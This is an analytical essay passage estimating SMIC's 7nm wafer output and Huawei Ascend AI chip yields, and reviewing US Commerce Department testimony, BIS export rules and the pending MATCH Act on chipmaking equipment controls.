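CSIS put SMIC's 7nm yield at 20% for fully working chips. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026* gives the same figure for accelerators from Cambricon, a Chinese rival to Huawei. Yield falls as chips get larger, so neither figure is a yield for the process as a whole.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The research group Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield because it expected to depend more on SMIC.

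The random-defect calculation used for the Bitcoin miner shows how much this could help. If 20% of the 665-square-millimetre dies work, there is on average one fatal defect per 413 square millimetres. At that density, about 38% of the 400-square-millimetre dies would work, as would about 77% of phone processors the size of the Kirin 9000S.

At a 20% yield, a wafer with about 80 of the largest dies would produce 16 that work, enough for eight 910Cs. A wafer holds about 143 of the smaller dies, and 54 would work, enough for 27 Ascend 950s. These figures ignore packaging losses and assume that N+3, the process used for the 950's dies, has no more defects than N+2. They also suggest that, if 20% is right for the 910C, it is too low for phone chips.

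### Ascend output and the dies from TSMC

In the best-known estimates of Ascend output for 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 units and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Neither number measures what SMIC made, because Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

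By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. Together these needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. SMIC certainly made some Ascend dies, but TSMC's alone could have covered every Ascend shipped in both years, with some left over for packaging losses.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, many of which Huawei could not finish for lack of memory. In the same article, they say Huawei would have produced 1.175 million Ascends that year if memory had been no constraint, which is hard to reconcile with almost 1.5 million from SMIC alone. They also write that 20,000 wafers a month could yield "millions" of Ascend dies a month, but at 80 dies to a wafer, the maximum is 1.6 million even if every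 die works.

The missing component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. China had stockpiled foreign HBM, mostly from Samsung, but was only beginning to make its own. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM in 2026 to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends that year unless it got more foreign HBM.

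Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips for 2026, although it is hardly more optimistic about Chinese HBM, which it thinks will support about 240,000 of them. Another 750,000 are a version of the 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory. The rest are 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM and 80,000 950s with smuggled HBM. Epoch AI modelled memory supply to get this estimate, so it provides no independent evidence about SMIC's wafers.

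Epoch's figures allow a calculation of how many wafers SMIC would need. They include 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would take about 3,300 wafers a month at 27 per wafer, or about 6,200 if only 20% of their dies worked. Forty million phones a year with processors as large as the Kirin 9030 would need another 15,000 wafers a month at a 50% yield. The total is between 18,000 and 21,000 wafers a month, which is about the same as Nikkei's figure for the whole country but only a third of SemiAnalysis's figure for SMIC in 2026.

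### Competition for wafers, and Hua Hong

Liang and Li (2026) report in the DigiTimes commentary *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that fifteen Chinese chipmakers were competing for that capacity by mid-2026. They consider it a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Cambricon alone was aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that Ascend supply could not keep up with demand. Either a lack of memory or a lack of wafers could explain the shortfall.

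This scarcity makes more sense if SMIC's real output is closer to Nikkei's figure than to SemiAnalysis's. Other possible explanations are that yields are below the 20% to 50% assumed here, or that Huawei's competitors take a large share of the wafers. Public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

SMIC may also be losing its position as the only Chinese foundry with a 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of the Hua Hong Group, at the government's direction rather than by choice. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, can reportedly make 7nm-class chips already and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

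That would add little to SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC but substantially to Nikkei's national total. Meanwhile, Huawei is equipping its own factories. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026, but they were writing while the factories were still under construction.

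## How the Commerce Department and Congress responded

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. The phone raised doubts about whether her department's export controls were working. Commerce officials have mostly answered that SMIC could make 7nm-class chips only in small numbers and with poor yields. Critics in Congress blamed the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for licensing sales to SMIC.

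### Raimondo's testimony

On 19 September 2023 Raimondo testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology at a hearing on subsidies for American chip factories. Huawei came up only briefly in the hearing, which is recorded in the committee's *Chips on the Table* (2024). Darrell Issa, a California Republican, told her that the launch had "bushwhacked" her and proved that China had reached 7nm. Huawei was still collecting royalties on telecoms technology although it could not do business in the US, and he asked how Commerce could use patent policy alongside export controls.

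Raimondo said the news of the phone had upset her. She said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". She would not discuss particular investigations, but said Commerce investigated whenever it found credible evidence that a company had evaded the controls.

Her claim was narrow. The phone had been on sale for about three weeks, so a lack of evidence was a weak guide to output, and she did not say how many chips would count as "scale". Phones don't need many wafers. Ten million Kirin processors a year would use about 1% of SMIC's present capacity. AI needs far more silicon, as Raimondo said later in the hearing when Rich McCormick of Georgia asked about American dependence on Taiwan: "AI consumes massive numbers of chips." She was talking about US supply, but the same point applies to Huawei, so low volume is a much bigger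 handicap for its AI accelerators than for its phones.

Two weeks later, Raimondo told a Senate committee that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that "we need different tools" to enforce the controls, according to Lim (2023), *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei's new phone*. She again declined to discuss investigations. As an example of enforcement, she cited the $300 million fine her department had imposed on Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, over its sales to Huawei.

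### The committee chairs' letter

Five days before the House hearing, ten Republicans in leadership posts on House committees wrote to Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they relied on press reports about the phone and inferred that SMIC had probably used American technology to make Huawei's processor, because such technology is used throughout the chip supply chain. They offered no evidence about particular machines or shipments. They wrote that the reports "suggest a violation", then treated the violation as a fact in the next paragraph.

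They also accused BIS of undermining its own rules. They wrote that members of Congress had warned it about loopholes for more than two years, yet it had kept granting licences worth "hundreds of billions of dollars" to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, such as SMIC. SMIC can account for only a small part of that sum, since it planned to spend a total of about $14 billion on plant and equipment in 2022 and 2023, across suppliers in all countries. A licence also only permits sales, and actual sales can be much lower than the amount licensed.

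The criticism is serious even without that figure. The 2020 listing allowed BIS to license general-purpose tools for SMIC. Unless BIS could check where each machine ended up, SMIC could use tools licensed for older production on its advanced lines too.

The letter's authors wanted the Commerce Department to:

- create a sanctions authority for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and use it to impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei;
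- bar imports of SMIC's chips, particularly those that pose a security risk;
- put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with a foreign direct product rule;
- refuse all licences for Huawei, its subsidiaries and spin-offs such as the phone brand Honor;
- refuse all licences for SMIC, including those for older processes;
- revoke both companies' existing licences;
- pursue criminal charges against their executives.

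Commerce could not have done all of this alone, because the Justice Department brings criminal charges. Part of the third demand had already been met, because both companies were on the Entity List and Huawei had its own foreign direct product rule. A similar rule for SMIC would have been a large step, because it could have covered machines that Dutch and Japanese companies make with American technology.

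The letter's signatories asked for a briefing by 28 September. BIS said publicly in September that it was investigating the "purported" 7nm chip, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*.

### Did SMIC break US law?

Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one of the letter's authors, put the question to Estevez at a hearing in March 2024, and Estevez answered "potentially, yes". He was willing to assume that SMIC had made the chip, but said he could not talk about any investigations "that may or may not be going".

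A case against SMIC over the sale would rest on the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, which can apply to a chip that is made in China and never leaves it. The government would have to show that:

1. SMIC's plant, or a machine essential to making the chip, was a direct product of the US technology or software that the rule specifies;
2. SMIC knew that Huawei or a listed affiliate was a party to the deal, or that the chip would go into a Huawei product;
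3. SMIC supplied the chip without a BIS licence.

The second point looks easy to prove, because HiSilicon designed the processor and Huawei sold the phone. BIS can check the third in its own records. The first would require evidence from inside the factory, since a teardown cannot identify the machines that made a chip. Still, it would be surprising if SMIC had no covered equipment on the production line, and Commerce had assumed in 2020 that SMIC needed American tools.

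Estevez said that SMIC had acquired its machines before the US equipment controls took effect. Even if every purchase was legal, the sale to Huawei could still be illegal, because the rule applies to the chips that the machines produce. Likewise, an American supplier's licence to sell to SMIC does not by itself allow SMIC to sell to Huawei. In November 2022, before the phone came out, SMIC gave an assurance that its technology and expansion complied with US rules, but it did not address the legality of sales to Huawei.

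BIS went further in May 2025, issuing guidance that warned that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips had probably been designed or made in violation of its rules, and that companies using them risked penalties. Because the guidance relied on a presumption about a class of chips, BIS did not have to prove the three points above against SMIC.

Neither Raimondo nor Estevez announced a case against SMIC in their testimony. Enforcement is easier against suppliers with American operations and assets, such as Seagate, than against a Chinese foundry whose records and staff US investigators cannot reach.

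### Tighter rules, 2023 to 2025

Estevez told McCaul's committee that SMIC's process was "low-yield" and would get worse. He said SMIC had obtained tools just below the most advanced kind, and that these "will ossify over time". Scanners and etchers need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, so a factory's yields should decline without this support even if the machines keep running. The South China Morning Post reported that US officials were pressing the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls, and trying to bring in Germany and South Korea, partly to cut off spare parts.

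Reuters reported in February 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department had sent dozens of American suppliers letters suspending their permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant. If the report is right, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had been allowing some of those sales until then, as its critics in Congress had complained.

BIS issued broader rules on 2 December 2024. It added 140 organisations to the Entity List, restricted more kinds of chipmaking equipment and, for the first time, controlled high-bandwidth memory, the component that Huawei's accelerators most lack. It also applied a foreign direct product rule to equipment bound for certain listed companies, including SMIC. This partly met the third demand in the 2023 letter, but BIS exempted equipment from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. The DUV scanners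 that SMIC needs for 7nm come from ASML and from Japan's Nikon, so the US still depended on its allies to restrict the most important machines.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who by then ran BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them within China. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimated roughly 800,000, four times as many. Their estimates include chips built from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, so the gap is easier to explain if Kessler was counting only what Huawei could have made in China.

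Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips would also use very little of SMIC's capacity. Assuming a 20% yield, or eight working Ascend 910Cs per wafer, it would take about 2,100 wafers a month. Even Nikkei's figure for China's advanced output, the lowest of the outside estimates, is several times that. But he warned Congress against a "false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up fast.

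As far as outsiders can tell, Estevez's prediction has not yet come true. SMIC moved to N+3 in 2025, and its factories ran at 97% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026. That doesn't disprove his argument about maintenance, because SMIC still gets some foreign servicing. Congress is now considering whether to cut off that servicing.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would require by law much of what BIS now decides for itself. Members introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Andy Kim lead the sponsors of the Senate version.

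Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), officials would list the equipment that China cannot yet make at comparable quality and in enough volume to meet 75% of demand from China and the other countries the bill targets. Commerce would then refuse licences to send this equipment anywhere in China, except to existing plants owned by foreign companies. The list would have to include every immersion DUV scanner, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. SMIC widely uses these scanners from ASML and Nikon on its 7nm lines, and nobody has confirmed that the Chinese alternative, made by SMEE, is in production use (Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*).

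The bill would also restrict supplies to every SMIC plant, however old its technology. Its supporters want to stop Chinese companies from buying equipment for older factories and then moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*. Restricting every plant would remove the need to guess how SMIC will use a general-purpose machine, but American suppliers would lose legitimate sales for 28nm and older production, which uses most of SMIC's capacity.

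The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the US would impose its own controls on their companies' equipment through the foreign direct product rule, according to Senator Andy Kim's office. The bill would also cover foreign goods with any American content, while current rules generally cover them only if that content exceeds a set share.

Servicing may matter as much as new sales, because SMIC already has many scanners. The Senate bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and advice on adjusting a process, in person or remotely. Denying SMIC all of this would test Estevez's prediction much more harshly than the present rules do.

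The substitute text offered in the House committee, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time and is softer in other ways:

| | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify equipment and plants | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies to match US controls | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
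| Licences to supply SMIC's plants | denial | presumption of denial |
| Expiry | none | after five years |

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no future administration could relax these controls on its own. In the House version, that protection would last only five years.

The Dutch government calls the bill an unacceptable extension of US jurisdiction. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, wants allies to agree on export controls through consultation. Beijing objected in July, when US lawmakers moved to add three China-related export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply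 chains*).

In early December 2026 the MATCH Act was still not law, and its supporters were trying to pass it as part of that defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of bills restricting advanced chip sales to China, which committee members wanted in the same package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). But the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was due in Washington that week to lobby against the act.

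### Have the controls failed?

The controls did not keep SMIC from going below 10nm, the limit stated in 2020. Commerce can better defend them by comparing Huawei's current chips with those it could buy before the controls. In 2020, TSMC was making Huawei's Kirin 9000 on a 5nm process. Six years later, Huawei's newest phone processor uses SMIC's N+3 process, which is about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5nm. Huawei has not regained access to manufacturing as advanced as it had before TSMC stopped supplying it, while its competitors have advanced several generations.

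There is less evidence on cost. Kirk Yang, a technology analyst quoted by Lim in 2023, thought the Mate 60 Pro's chip probably lost money and that older equipment could make production take two or three times as long. Multi-patterning adds steps, but SMIC does not publish what its 7nm-class chips cost to make or how much profit they earn.

One objection to the controls is that they also gave China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. Before the restrictions, Huawei had little need for SMIC's advanced processes because it could buy from TSMC, and SMIC had little reason to help Chinese toolmakers improve inferior machines when it could buy the best foreign ones. Huawei's own factories and Hua Hong's reported move into 7nm-class production fit this pattern.

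China was already developing its own chip industry, however. SMIC was describing N+1 to analysts ten months before the US added it to the Entity List. Raimondo told the House science committee that she believed China had a fund of about $145 billion for semiconductors alone. The controls may well have sped up this effort, but nobody can measure by how much. Chinese substitutes have made the least visible progress in lithography.

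China could experience both effects, with the harm coming first and the benefit later. Raimondo said at the same hearing that the US could do only so much on defence, and that what it does "on offense", by investing in its own industry, matters much more.

The equipment controls only partly explain Huawei's supply of AI chips. Its stock of Ascend dies from TSMC points to a failure to police chip sales, which would have happened whatever machines SMIC had. If memory limits Huawei's output more than processor dies do, as SemiAnalysis expected for 2026, the memory controls of December 2024 may have limited its AI chip production more than any of the restrictions on SMIC.
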